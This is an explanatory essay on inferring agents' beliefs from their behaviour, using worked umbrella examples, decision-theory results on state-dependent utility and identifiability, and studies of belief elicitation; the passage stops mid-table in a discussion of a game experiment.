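# Inferring agents' beliefs from behaviour: why the results are hard to validate and what simulated agents can show

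## Beliefs, actions, and inference in both directions

Inferring beliefs from behaviour means working out what an agent takes to be true from what it does. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it to pursue a goal, such as a person, a rat, a robot or a piece of software. People make these inferences constantly, mostly without noticing. For example, a neighbour who sets off with an umbrella under a clear sky probably expects rain. Researchers in several fields have formalised this reasoning. They make explicit mathematical assumptions about how beliefs lead to actions, then use them to calculate backwards from an action to the belief behind it.

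In this research, a belief is the probability an agent assigns to a state of the world or to an effect of its own actions. In *Bayesian Theory of Mind*, Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2011) model a person's uncertainty about where something is as a probability distribution over possible worlds in which it is in different places. A belief can be false. In one of their examples, a student named Harold walks to the campus library on a Sunday and finds the door locked. An onlooker who concludes that Harold thought the library was open is right about his belief, even though the library was shut.

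An agent's behaviour depends on what it wants as well as what it believes. Harold, for example, also wanted a book. Researchers represent what an agent wants as a goal or, more generally, as a reward, which is a number for how much the agent values each outcome. The number is negative for outcomes the agent would rather avoid. To get from beliefs and rewards to behaviour, researchers also need a choice model, which is an assumed rule that turns beliefs and goals into probabilities of actions. The rule gives probabilities because people make mistakes, hesitate and change their minds, and a rule that treated mistakes as impossible would fail as soon as someone made one.

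The forward problem is to predict what an agent will do, given its beliefs and goals, and the backward problem is to infer from its actions what it believed.

An agent can be wrong about the present state of the world or about how the world works, and either error can lead to the same mistake. Someone who comes home soaked may have thought rain was unlikely, or may have trusted an umbrella that turns inside out in the wind. *Where Do You Think You're Going?* (Reddy, Dragan and Levine, 2018) focuses on beliefs about how actions affect the world, and mentions skidding on an icy road as an example of what can go wrong. The driver may know exactly where the car is and still expect the brakes to work as they do on dry tarmac. Braking hard is then a bad action, though it would be nearly optimal if the driver's belief were true.

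### The umbrella, forward and backward

Take a person deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Let b be the chance of rain the person believes in, L the loss from getting wet, and c the cost of carrying the thing around. Leaving it at home means an expected loss of bL. Taking it costs c whatever the weather. Carrying is therefore better by bL − c, and a common choice model makes the probability of carrying

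P(umbrella) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(bL − c)))

where a measures how consistently the person picks the better option. At a = 0 the person might as well toss a coin; as a grows, the better option becomes a near certainty. The formula is the two-option case of the softmax rule, under which the probability of each action is proportional to the exponential of a times its value. Much of this literature uses the same rule with different letters. Baker and colleagues write β for the consistency, and others divide by a "temperature", which is 1/a.

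With a = 1, L = 10 and c = 3, the person is indifferent when b = 0.3. In the forward problem, a person who puts the chance of rain at 0.2 has bL − c = −1 and carries the umbrella with probability 0.27. A person who puts it at 0.6 has bL − c = 3 and carries the umbrella with probability 0.95.

Now go backward. An onlooker knows a, L and c, and knows that b is either 0.2 or 0.6, but has no idea which and gives each a prior probability of one half. The person walks out with an umbrella. Bayes' rule weights each candidate belief by how strongly it predicted what happened:

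P(b = 0.6 | umbrella) = (0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.78

If the person had walked out without one, the same calculation with 0.05 and 0.73 in place of 0.95 and 0.27 would have given 0.06.

| Believed chance of rain | Probability of carrying | Probability of not carrying | Onlooker's probability for this belief after seeing an umbrella | The same after seeing none |
|---|---|---|---|---|
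| 0.2 | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.22 | 0.94 |
| 0.6 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.06 |

The missing umbrella is much stronger evidence than a carried one. People who think rain likely hardly ever leave without an umbrella, while people who think it unlikely still take one about a quarter of the time, so an umbrella is only about three and a half times as probable under the higher belief. The prior matters too. If the onlooker had initially given b = 0.6 a probability of only 0.1, because the forecast was good and most people had read it, seeing an umbrella would have raised that probability to just 0.28.

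In general form the backward problem is

P(beliefs, goals | actions) ∝ P(actions | beliefs, goals) × P(beliefs, goals)

The first term on the right is the solution to the forward problem, computed once for every combination of beliefs and goals under consideration. The second is how likely the onlooker thought each combination was before seeing anything. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the results still need to be scaled to add up to one.

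Goals appear on the left because an observer seldom knows them. The umbrella calculation took L and c as given, but an observer who doesn't know them can mistake a fear of getting wet for an expectation of rain. *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (Ying, Truong and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of following a friend to a restaurant, which makes sense only if the friend is hungry and also knows a good one.

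### When beliefs change along the way

The umbrella example involves only one observation, but most behaviour comes in sequences, and agents learn as they go. Such agents are usually described with a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied ideas from operations research to choosing good actions in these settings. In a POMDP, the agent cannot see the state of the world directly. It receives an observation that depends on the state, perhaps a noisy one, updates its belief, and acts. The action brings a reward or penalty and may change the state, and then the cycle repeats. ("Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action.) A good action in a POMDP may bring no reward itself and only give the agent information.

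The umbrella example can be extended to a belief that changes. Suppose the neighbour leaves without the umbrella, sees dark clouds from the gate and goes back to fetch it. Suppose also that dark clouds are three times as likely before rain as before a dry day, and that the neighbour knows this. Seeing them raises a believed chance of rain of 0.2 to 0.43, and one of 0.6 to 0.82. Ignoring the extra walk, the probability of fetching the umbrella is then 0.78 in the first case and 0.99 in the second. The onlooker multiplies the probabilities of leaving without the umbrella and then fetching it, which gives 0.73 × 0.78 = 0.57 for a neighbour who started at 0.2 and 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.05 for one who started at 0.6. The probability that the neighbour started at 0.2 and has since moved to 0.43 is therefore 0.92. Fetching the umbrella barely affected the onlooker's inference about the starting belief,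 because either neighbour would probably have fetched it after seeing the clouds. To make this inference, the onlooker had to know that the neighbour saw the clouds and how the neighbour would interpret them.

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum called this kind of reasoning "inverse planning" in *Action understanding as inverse planning* (2009), and their 2011 paper applied it to beliefs and desires together. The 2011 paper uses a small map of a campus, where a hungry graduate student leaves the office to find lunch. Three food trucks (Korean, Lebanese and Mexican) visit the campus, but there are only two parking spots, and a building hides one of them. The student can see the Korean truck from the start, walks past it, looks behind the building, finds the Lebanese truck there and turns back to the Korean one.

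Most people who watch this conclude that the student wanted the Mexican truck, which never appears. The same conclusion follows mathematically by elimination. A student who liked Korean food best would have stopped at the first truck, and one who liked Lebanese best would have stayed at the second. The detour is also evidence that the student thought the hidden spot might not be empty, because a student convinced that it was empty would have had no reason to go and look.

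Baker and colleagues compute this by treating the student as a POMDP agent. Each action subtracts 1 from the student's total reward, and eating at a truck adds an amount that depends on how much the student likes it. After each observation, the student multiplies their belief in each possible arrangement of trucks by the probability of that observation under that arrangement, then normalises the results. The student chooses actions by the softmax rule. The program uses a grid of possible rewards, with seven levels for each truck from −20 to 100, and a similar grid of starting beliefs. It approximately solves the student's planning problem for each set of rewards, calculates how probable the observed path is under each combination of rewards and starting beliefs, and applies Bayes' rule.

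The researchers then showed such scenes to 16 people, who rated how much the student liked each truck and what the student had initially thought was behind the building. Across 54 scenes, the program's answers correlated with the average ratings at 0.90 for desires and 0.76 for beliefs. The correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.11 in a simpler version that assumed the student knew where every truck was, and to 0.61 and 0.39 in another where the student held beliefs but never updated them. So the program had to model beliefs and how they change to reproduce the onlookers' judgments. The experiment could not test whether those judgments were right, because the student was a coloured shape on a screen and had no beliefs. Baker and colleagues plausibly suggest that the results were worse for beliefs because actions reveal them less directly than desires. For example, reaching for a glass shows that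 someone wants a drink more directly than it shows what she thinks is in the glass.

Later actions can reveal earlier beliefs. Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind*, use puzzles in which a player searches a maze for keys hidden in boxes. When the player leaves box 1 behind and goes to box 3, the player probably believed from the beginning that the key was in box 3. When that box turns out to be empty, the player's current belief changes at once, but the conclusion about the original belief stands. Mattila, Lourenço and colleagues (2019), in *What Did Your Adversary Believe?*, found that over 1,000 simulated runs, estimates of an agent's past beliefs had a lower average error when they took into account what the agent did afterwards.

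The distinction between the state of the world and how it works also matters again for sequences of actions, because an agent's beliefs about how the world works determine how its other beliefs change. Wu, Schrater and Pitkow (2018), in *Inverse Rational Control*, separate the two in a foraging task. Food appears and disappears, out of sight, in two boxes, and a coloured light on each box gives an unreliable hint about whether there is food inside. The forager has a belief about each box, which changes from moment to moment, and an internal model of the task, which includes how fast food comes and goes. In their simulation, the first box, when empty, refills with probability 0.15 per time step, but the forager assumes 0.2. So one step after emptying that box, before looking at the light, it overestimates the chance of new food by a third. The forager has reasoned correctly from a wrong model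 to a wrong belief, and Wu and colleagues try to infer both the model and the belief.

### Who asks the question

Cognitive scientists study the backward problem because they want to know how people solve it. Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing*, extended the earlier work so that the onlooker also infers what the agent has perceived. Economists want to predict choices. Manski (2004), in *Measuring Expectations*, describes their task as inferring both the probabilities people have in mind and the utilities they attach to outcomes, though economists usually assumed the probabilities were correct and inferred only the utilities. Neuroscientists such as Wu and colleagues need to estimate what an animal believes at each moment before they can look for that belief in its brain. More recently, Nicoletti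 and Celani (2026), in *Decoding behavior with minimal and interpretable agent models*, reconstruct decision processes from behaviour alone and apply their method to rats and mice.

In machine learning, the motive for inferring beliefs is often practical. Reddy and colleagues want a machine to work out what a person who is steering badly expected the controls to do, so that it can help that person steer. Newer programs use a language model for part of the modelling. In *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (2025), a language model serves as the choice model, supplying the probabilities of actions given goals and beliefs. In signal processing, Mattila and colleagues imagine an adversary that tracks "us" through a noisy sensor and acts on what it concludes. They want to know its beliefs to anticipate its next move.

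### What a record of behaviour leaves out

These researchers start from quite different records, but each observes or assumes some things and tries to infer others.

| Setting | Available | Hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Food trucks (Baker and colleagues) | The map, the student's path, what is in view at each step | Beliefs about the hidden spot; liking for each truck |
| Foraging (Wu and colleagues) | The forager's actions and the coloured lights it sees | Beliefs about food in each box; the assumed rates; how costly each action feels |
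| Assisted control (Reddy and colleagues) | Situations, actions, and the goals of the practice tasks | What the person expected each action to do |
| Adversary (Mattila and colleagues) | Our own movements, its actions, its sensor's error rates and its decision rule | Its sensor readings and its beliefs |

Some entries in the left-hand column assume more than an observer would usually know. Outside a laboratory, an observer rarely has a list of everything a person has seen, and an adversary is unlikely to reveal its sensor's error rates. But even under the most generous assumptions, belief stays in the right-hand column. Reddy and colleagues face this problem. A program can learn how the real world behaves from records of a situation, an action and what happened next, but to learn how a person thinks the world behaves, it would need records of what the person expected to happen next, which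 nobody made.

Almost all ordinary data are like this. A camera by the front door can record the weather, the time and whether the umbrella went out every day for ten years without ever recording b. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) point out that records of people's movements contain no labels for beliefs or desires. They argue that without such labels, nobody can distinguish a program that has inferred a mental state from one that has only learned a pattern of behaviour that goes along with it. They therefore work with simulated pedestrians who choose among 24 destinations. All 24 are open, but some of the pedestrians believe that some are closed. Doering and colleagues know what each pedestrian believes because they set those beliefs.

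## Why behaviour alone does not settle what an agent believes

Nobody can set the beliefs of people on a real pavement. The usual substitute for knowing them is to check whether the inferred beliefs fit what the people did, and there is a short argument that this isn't good enough:

1. Records of real agents contain their actions and circumstances, but not their beliefs.
2. Many combinations of belief, goal and choice model lead to the same actions.
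3. So a good fit to the actions cannot show that the inferred belief is the right one.

The first premise has some exceptions. Researchers can ask people what they believe, though an answer is also behaviour and can mislead in its own ways. They cannot ask rats or pedestrians in old video footage. The argument relies mainly on the second premise, and how far that premise holds depends on what the observer already knows about the agent.

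### One umbrella, several beliefs

In the umbrella formula, the believed chance of rain, b, and the loss from getting wet, L, appear only as the product bL. Someone who puts the chance of rain at 0.4 and would lose 10 by getting wet has bL = 4, as does someone who puts it at 0.8 and would lose 5. With a = 1 and a loss of 3 from carrying the umbrella, each of them takes it with probability 0.73. Varying the umbrella's weight doesn't distinguish them, because a heavier umbrella lowers both probabilities by the same amount. An observer who watched for ten years, with umbrellas of every weight, could work out a and bL exactly but would still know almost nothing about b.

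A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of a given kind would determine it uniquely under the stated assumptions. Here the product bL is identifiable but b alone is not, because a strong belief with low stakes can produce the same behaviour as a weak belief with high stakes.

Agents with different beliefs can also behave the same way if they turn those beliefs into choices differently. For example, someone who thinks the chance of rain is 0.16 but overreacts to small chances might act on the square root of that probability, 0.4. They would then make the same choices as someone with the same preferences who believes the chance is 0.4 and acts on it directly.

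| Believed chance of rain | Loss from getting wet | How the person acts on the belief | Probability of carrying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | At face value | 0.73 |
| 0.4 | 10 | At face value | 0.73 |
| 0.8 | 5 | At face value | 0.73 |
| 0.16 | 10 | On its square root | 0.73 |

Observed behaviour can still rule out some combinations of belief and loss. A belief of 0.2 with a loss of 10, taken at face value, predicts an umbrella on only 27% of mornings, and a few weeks of observation would show that this is wrong. But those observations would not rule out any row of the table.

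### Bets, and what money is worth in the rain

The obvious remedy is to change the stakes by a known amount. An experimenter could fine the person M whenever rain catches them without the umbrella. The expected loss from leaving it at home becomes b(L + M), so each extra unit of fine raises the highest carrying cost the person should accept by b, and the onlooker can infer the belief from that increase. With a fine of 10, the person who gives rain a probability of 0.4 should accept a carrying cost of up to 8, and the person who gives it 0.8 should accept up to 12. This is essentially a bet on the weather, and economists have tried to infer beliefs from bets since the 1930s.

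However, the experimenter has to know how much each person minds the fine. Suppose the person who believes 0.4 is short of money on wet days, perhaps because of taxi fares, and so minds each unit of the fine twice as much. The fine then adds 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 per unit to the expected loss, the same as for the person who believes 0.8, so the experimenter again cannot tell the two apart.

Economists call this state-dependent utility, which means that the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world in which it arrives. Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, sets out the general result. Suppose an agent values a bet x at

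Σ p(s) u_s(x_s)

where p(s) is the agent's probability for state s and u_s(x_s) is the value of what the bet pays in that state. Now take any other belief q that gives every state some chance, and rescale the values state by state:

ũ_s = (p(s) / q(s)) × u_s

In every state q(s)ũ_s equals p(s)u_s, so the totals are equal and the agent ranks all bets in the same order. An observer who had seen the agent choose between all conceivable bets could not tell whether its beliefs were p or q. The problem goes back at least to the economist Jacques Drèze's 1961 work. Leonard Savage, whose 1954 axioms are the classic foundation for inferring beliefs from bets, told Robert Aumann in a letter that he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along".

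An earlier draft, Tsakas (2023), gives an example. A woman's husband is paralysed and may recover within the year. She is indifferent between buying and not buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed. If she values money equally whether or not he recovers, she must put the chance of his recovery at 0.90. But she might well value money more if he were healthy and they could spend it together. If she would value it three times as much then, the same indifference implies a belief of 0.75, and if nine times as much, 0.5.

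Some agents like this would give themselves away by choosing inconsistently, but others would not. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, works through several versions of a case from Aumann's letter to Savage, in which a Mr Smith bets on whether his wife will survive an operation. If her death would make him more cautious with money, the event he prefers to bet on can change with the size of the stakes, and an observer would notice the inconsistency. If her death would instead make him enjoy everything half as much, his bets satisfy all of Savage's axioms. But even if he thinks survival and death equally likely, a standard analysis of his bets implies that he puts the chance of survival at two thirds. If her death would leave him indifferent to money, the analysis implies that he thinks her death impossible. The only safe conclusion Baccelli finds in such bets is that if Smith cares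 at all what he is paid in some event, he must give that event some chance of happening.

Decision theorists have found ways to identify an agent's beliefs, but these require more than ordinary choices. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) also uses the agent's preferences in a hypothetical case where the probabilities are known. *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this system depends on an arbitrary choice of those probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique belief, though a different set of axioms does. *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016) presents a later version of that approach, which uses a second set of preferences over lotteries in which the state itself is part of the prize. Smith, for instance, would have to say whether he prefers a modest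 sum in a world where his wife lives or a large sum in a world where she dies, a choice nobody can actually offer him.

Tsakas keeps to real bets but changes what they are about. Suppose the paralysed man is in a drug trial, and his wife knows that he has a 50% chance of getting the drug and otherwise gets a placebo. An experimenter offers her bets on which he got, some of them valid only if he recovers and some only if he doesn't. Each set of bets pays out in one state of his health, so what money is worth in the other no longer matters. Say her bets show that she would put the chance of his having had the drug at two thirds if he recovers and one quarter if he doesn't. Only one overall chance of recovery, r, squares this with the known 50%:

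(2/3)r + (1/4)(1 − r) = 1/2, so r = 0.6

Her belief that he recovers on the placebo is then 0.6 × (1/3) / 0.5 = 0.4, which is what she would have believed if there had been no trial. Tsakas still has to assume that once she knows whether her husband is well, she doesn't care which pill he took. This is much easier to accept than assuming that she doesn't care whether he is well. But the method needs someone to find a suitable trial and offer the bets, and a record of what people happened to do includes no such trial or bets.

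### Why the simplest explanation is no guide

Most people would find the umbrella carrier in the table who acts on square roots too contrived to take seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a general preference for simple explanations is not enough to choose among the remaining explanations. They split an agent into a reward and a "planner", which is any rule that turns a reward into behaviour. The planner includes any biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs.

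Their first theorem is that for any behaviour and any reward, some planner produces that behaviour when given that reward. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the behaviour. Such a planner is implausible, so they next ask whether a preference for simple explanations rules it out. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out.

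Choosing the simplest explanation of a person's behaviour does not settle what they believe. A full explanation of when someone takes an umbrella has to reproduce the whole pattern, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest program that produces the pattern. One explanation is that the person follows this pattern and wants nothing. Another is that the person earns a point for each action in the pattern and always takes the action with the most points. Each adds only about a line to the program, so both are about as simple as an explanation can be, but neither includes a belief about rain.

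A sensible explanation would have to specify how much the person minds getting wet, how they judge the sky and how often they forget. Armstrong and Mindermann show how much detail this requires with an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A proper explanation would have to give the exact size of this bias and explain why it seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

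Favouring simpler explanations also fails to separate an explanation from one that reverses both the person's preferences and their way of choosing. Someone who dislikes getting wet and picks the better option behaves just like someone who loves getting wet and reliably picks the worse one. The second description adds only a couple of minus signs to make these reversals.

The argument is not conclusive. Program length depends on the programming language, so Armstrong and Mindermann have to restrict it to "reasonable" languages. They also conjecture, with supporting examples, that sensible explanations are substantially longer than the ones they call degenerate. Their subject is preferences, and they treat beliefs as part of the planner, but the degenerate explanations can leave out beliefs as easily as preferences.

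People nevertheless infer what others believe and want all the time, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that people must share assumptions about what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these assumptions do not come from observation alone. This seems right. Researchers who adopt the softmax rule make a similar assumption, which is reasonable for many purposes. But the belief they infer is only as trustworthy as the rule, and the behaviour they are explaining can't by itself show that the rule is correct.

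### Two models of the same patients

Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, assume that the observer knows the agent's goal and knows that it always takes the action it expects to be best. They also assume grounding, which means that for every decision open to the agent in its training environment, the probabilities it assigns to the results are exactly right. They define a belief as any statement of probability that follows from the agent's internal model, a set of equations for how each variable depends on others. This includes beliefs about what would happen if someone set one of the variables by hand.

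In Bellot and colleagues' example, an AI system chooses between treatment 0 and treatment 1 for a disease that blood pressure also influences. Blood pressure and the outcome are each coded as 0 or 1, and an outcome of 1 is better. There are five equally common kinds of patient, and nobody can tell which kind a given patient is. The example includes two internal models that the AI might have, here called A and B. Each pair of outcomes in the table lists the result of treatment 0 first, then treatment 1.

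| Kind of patient | Blood pressure in training | Outcomes in training, both models | Outcomes with blood pressure set to 1, model A | Outcomes with blood pressure set to 1, model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1, 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | 0.8, 0.4 |

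In training, treatment 1 does better by 0.6 to 0.4 whichever model the AI has. Then the hospital starts sending the AI patients who also take a second drug that sets their blood pressure to 1. An AI with model A expects treatment 1 to do better by 0.8 to 0.2 and prescribes it. An AI with model B expects treatment 0 to do better by 0.8 to 0.4 and prescribes that. The models agree about patients of kinds 1 and 4, who already had a blood pressure of 1 in training. Patients of kinds 2, 3 and 5 never had it in training, so the data don't constrain what the AI believes would happen to them at that pressure.

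Bellot and colleagues' Theorem 1 gives the exact condition under which the training data rule out at least one decision in the new situation. It compares the worst that one treatment could do with the best that the other could do. In training, 40% of patients on treatment 1 had a blood pressure of 1 and did well, and they would still do well. The other 60%, whose blood pressure was 0, might all do badly once the drug raises it, so the lowest average the AI could expect from treatment 1 is 0.4. On treatment 0, 20% had a blood pressure of 1 and did well, and the same unknown 60% might all do well, so the highest possible average is 0.8. The AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 could therefore be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, as it is in model B. In the reverse comparison, the worst case for treatment 0 is 0.2 and the best case for treatment 1 is 1, so the advantage of treatment 0 could be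 as low as −0.8.

Both numbers are negative, so the observer can't exclude either treatment. If either had been positive, one treatment would have come out ahead in every model that fits the data. In this example, with no other information about the patient, the condition for ruling out treatment 0 reduces to

P₁(pressure 1, good outcome) + P₀(pressure 1, bad outcome) > 1

where P₁ and P₀ are the proportions among training patients on treatments 1 and 0. Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. It can exceed 1 only if a blood pressure of 1 was already common in training. If the two proportions had been 0.8 and 0.7, for instance, the observer would have known that the AI would not choose treatment 0. So behaviour is a decent guide to what an agent will do in situations like those it has already met, and a poor one elsewhere.

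Even in the original example, the data narrow the possible range of the AI's expected advantage for treatment 1 from between −1 and 1 to between −0.4 and 0.8. Observing the AI in several environments can narrow the range further if its beliefs are correct in each. Weaker assumptions widen the range. If the AI's beliefs about training can be off by up to 0.1 on a standard measure of distance between probability distributions, the two lower limits fall from −0.4 and −0.8 to −0.55 and −0.88. If the AI learns only that something about blood pressure will change, but not how, both limits fall to −1 and the observer knows no more than before seeing the data.

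These are worst cases, and they count every model that fits the data, however strange. A doctor might sensibly reject model B as medically absurd, but would be using knowledge of medicine and not the AI's behaviour.

Some beliefs are harder to infer even where nothing has changed. Bellot and colleagues consider whether an AI believes its decisions are fair, meaning that a person would have fared equally well if they had belonged to a different group, such as another sex or race. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and people in one group average 0.6. The AI might believe that the same people would have averaged anything from 0 to 1 in the other group, so the gap could be anything from −0.6 to 0.4. Whatever the AI does, this range has a width of 1 and includes zero. An observer can therefore never show from behaviour that the AI believes its decisions are unfair, or that it believes they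 are even roughly fair.

Behaviour does put some limits on what an agent can believe about harm, in the sense of leaving someone worse off than a default decision would have. Say a treatment helps 60% of patients and the default would have helped 40%. Those 40% might all be among the patients the treatment helps, in which case it harms nobody, or all among those it fails, in which case it harms 40%. The AI could therefore believe that the treatment harms anywhere from none to 40% of patients, but no more.

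### When actions do fix beliefs

The second premise is sometimes false. *Inverse Filtering for Hidden Markov Models with Applications to Counter-Adversarial Autonomous Systems* (Mattila, Rojas and colleagues, 2020) proves that an observer can sometimes recover an agent's exact beliefs from its actions. In that paper, the agent is an adversary that chooses the action with the lowest expected cost under its beliefs.

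The umbrella needs a small change to show how this works, because carrying or not carrying is too coarse an action. Take a stallholder who sells umbrellas and decides each morning how many to bring. The ideal number is 100 on a wet day and 20 on a dry one, and the cost of bringing the wrong number is the square of the error. At the best choice u, the expected cost is flat, so its slope is zero:

2b(u − 100) + 2(1 − b)(u − 20) = 0, so u = 20 + 80b

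The number of umbrellas a stallholder brings on a single morning is enough to infer their estimate of the chance of rain. A stallholder who brings 52 must put it at 0.4, and one who brings 84 must put it at 0.8.

The theorem has three main conditions, and the stall shows why each matters.

- **The observer knows the cost function.** If running short on a wet day is six times as costly as the observer supposes, a stallholder who believes 0.4 also brings 84, and the trade-off between belief and stakes is back.
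- **Nothing limits the choice.** If the van holds only 50 umbrellas, everyone who puts the chance of rain above 0.375 brings 50.
- **The costs in different states differ enough.** Formally, the slopes of the costs in each state, with a row of ones underneath, must form a matrix of full column rank, meaning that no column is a combination of the others. Suppose there are also showery days, for which 60 umbrellas are ideal. A stallholder who brings 60 may be certain of showers or may think wet and dry equally likely. One number can't settle a belief about three kinds of weather, though a second choice, such as how many raincoats to bring, might.

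The cost must also be a smooth, bowl-shaped function of the action, and the agent must not make mistakes. Mattila and colleagues write that an observer can infer nothing specific about an adversary's beliefs from its actions without prior assumptions about its preferences and constraints. The conditions are plausible for a machine whose design the observer knows, but much less plausible for a person travelling to work.

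Another way to get a definite answer is to assume that the agent's beliefs are correct on average. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, describes an analyst who knows the true state each time the agent acts. The analyst uses many such records to calculate a "revealed posterior", the probability of each state given the action. If it rained on 70% of the days when someone took an umbrella, the revealed posterior for rain is 0.7. That is also the person's average belief on those days, provided they start with the right chance of rain and interpret the sky correctly. If they always expect the worst, the figure describes only the weather. The method therefore can't detect false beliefs of that kind, which are often what the observer wants to find. For the agent's goals, Krishnamurthy reports the whole set of rewards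 that would explain the data, which is more honest than choosing one when the data don't single one out.

### Whether there is anything to miss

A sceptic may say that there is no hidden belief to find. On a view associated with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, saying that an agent believes something means that treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well. Bellot and colleagues give the example of a bear that hibernates as if it believed that cold weather makes food scarce. They adopt this way of speaking and make no claim about what goes on inside an AI. Tsakas notes a similar split in economics, where some researchers assume that people really have the beliefs in question and others treat a belief as a parameter that has meaning only within a model. If a belief is just whatever best predicts behaviour, two accounts that predict equally well are equally right, and an observer who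 can't choose between them has missed nothing.

But rival accounts seldom keep predicting equally well. Models A and B matched perfectly until the second drug arrived. Similarly, the neighbour who believes 0.4 and would lose 10 behaves like the neighbour who believes 0.8 and would lose 5 until both see dark clouds, which again triple the odds of rain. Their beliefs then rise to 0.67 and 0.92, bL becomes 6.7 for the first and 4.6 for the second, and with a carrying cost of 3 they take the umbrella with probabilities of 0.98 and 0.83. Predicting what each will do under a dark sky therefore requires knowing which neighbour has which belief and loss.

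A record of an agent's behaviour does not settle what the agent believes, even on the "as if" view. Defenders of that view can reasonably say that a belief is whatever best predicts all of an agent's behaviour, including what it would do in situations that have never come up. But the record covers only the situations that did come up, so the belief still depends on facts that the record leaves out.

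The view is more plausible for the rescaled beliefs from decision theory. The clouds distinguish the two neighbours only because carrying an umbrella is equally inconvenient for them in any weather. If every value can vary with the state, the two accounts rank all bets in the same order, and still do so after any new evidence that is interpreted the same way under both. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up to Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, compares such ties with two physical theories that agree on all possible data. In physics the tie is harmless because either theory can be used to make predictions. The post argues that preferences are different because people use them for more than predicting what the agent will do next. The same reason applies to beliefs.

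The question is easier to answer for a simulated agent. One program might store 0.4 and 10 in its memory and another 0.8 and 5. They would carry umbrellas equally often on ordinary mornings, but a programmer could open the files and see that they differ. It is much less clear whether people have anything like a stored number for the chance of rain, and for them the "as if" view may turn out to be partly right. Even then, it can matter which account an observer picks. In Baccelli's example, Mr Smith is a surgeon who knows the operation well, and his wife wants his opinion before she decides whether to have it. He thinks her chances are even, but a decision theorist who went by his bets would tell her two in three.

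## Asking the agent, or asking onlookers, what it believes

Mr Smith's wife could learn what her husband thinks of her chances more easily by asking him. Researchers can do the same with anyone able to answer. If people reported their beliefs accurately, researchers could score an inference just by comparing it with what the person said. When an agent can't answer, researchers can ask onlookers what it seemed to believe and treat their judgments as the standard.

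### Paying for an honest probability

People with nothing to gain from an answer may not think hard about it, and some may prefer not to be candid, so economists often pay for accuracy. They use a scoring rule, a formula that sets the payment according to the probability a person states and what then happens. The most common rule is quadratic. If someone states that the chance of rain is r and the top payment is 10 cents, the rule pays 10(1 − (1 − r)²) cents if it rains and 10(1 − r²) cents if it stays dry.

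| Stated chance of rain | Payment if it rains | Payment if it stays dry | Expected payment, given a belief of 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.7 | 9.1 | 5.1 | 7.9 |
| 0.9 | 9.9 | 1.9 | 7.5 |
| 1.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 7.0 |

The truthful answer has the highest expected payment, because stating r when you believe b lowers the expected payment by 10(r − b)² cents. Economists call a rule with this property proper. A linear rule that pays 10r cents for rain and 10(1 − r) cents for a dry day isn't proper, although it looks just as fair. Under that rule, someone who believes the chance of rain is 0.7 would expect 5.8 cents from saying so and 7 cents from claiming to be certain of rain.

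Under the quadratic rule, being wrong by 0.1 costs a tenth of a cent on average, so people who aren't sure whether they believe 0.6 or 0.7 lose almost nothing by guessing. Larger payments give them more reason to think, but also more reason to play safe by stating 0.5, which pays the same whatever happens. Wolff and Folli, in *Why Is Belief-Action Consistency so Low?*, deal with this by paying in lottery tickets for a fixed prize. A more accurate report then raises the chance of winning, and a dislike of risk should no longer distort what people report.

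A scoring rule is still a bet, so state-dependent utility can distort the answers it produces too. If Smith would enjoy money half as much after his wife's death, he does best by reporting her chance of survival as two thirds, the same wrong figure his other bets gave. Paying him in lottery tickets doesn't help, because the prize would also be worth half as much to him if she died. Asking him without payment avoids this problem but gives him no reward for answering carefully.

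The payment formula can also affect answers when theory implies it shouldn't. Palfrey and Wang (2009), in *On eliciting beliefs in strategic games*, asked 48 students to forecast other people's moves in a simple game and paid a third of them under each of three rules. The quadratic and logarithmic rules are both proper, so they should have produced similar forecasts. But the average forecast was 16 percentage points from 50% under the quadratic rule and 10 points under the logarithmic rule. It was 19 points from 50% under the linear rule, which rewards exaggeration.

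### Asking can change what people do

Rutström and Wilcox (2008), in *Stated Beliefs Versus Inferred Beliefs*, tested whether stating beliefs changes how people play. Each pair of students played this game 36 times with the same partner:

| | Column player chooses left | Column player chooses right |
|---|---|---|
| Row player chooses up | Row gets $3.80 | Column gets $0.20 |
| Row player chooses down | Column gets $0.20 | Row gets $0.20 |

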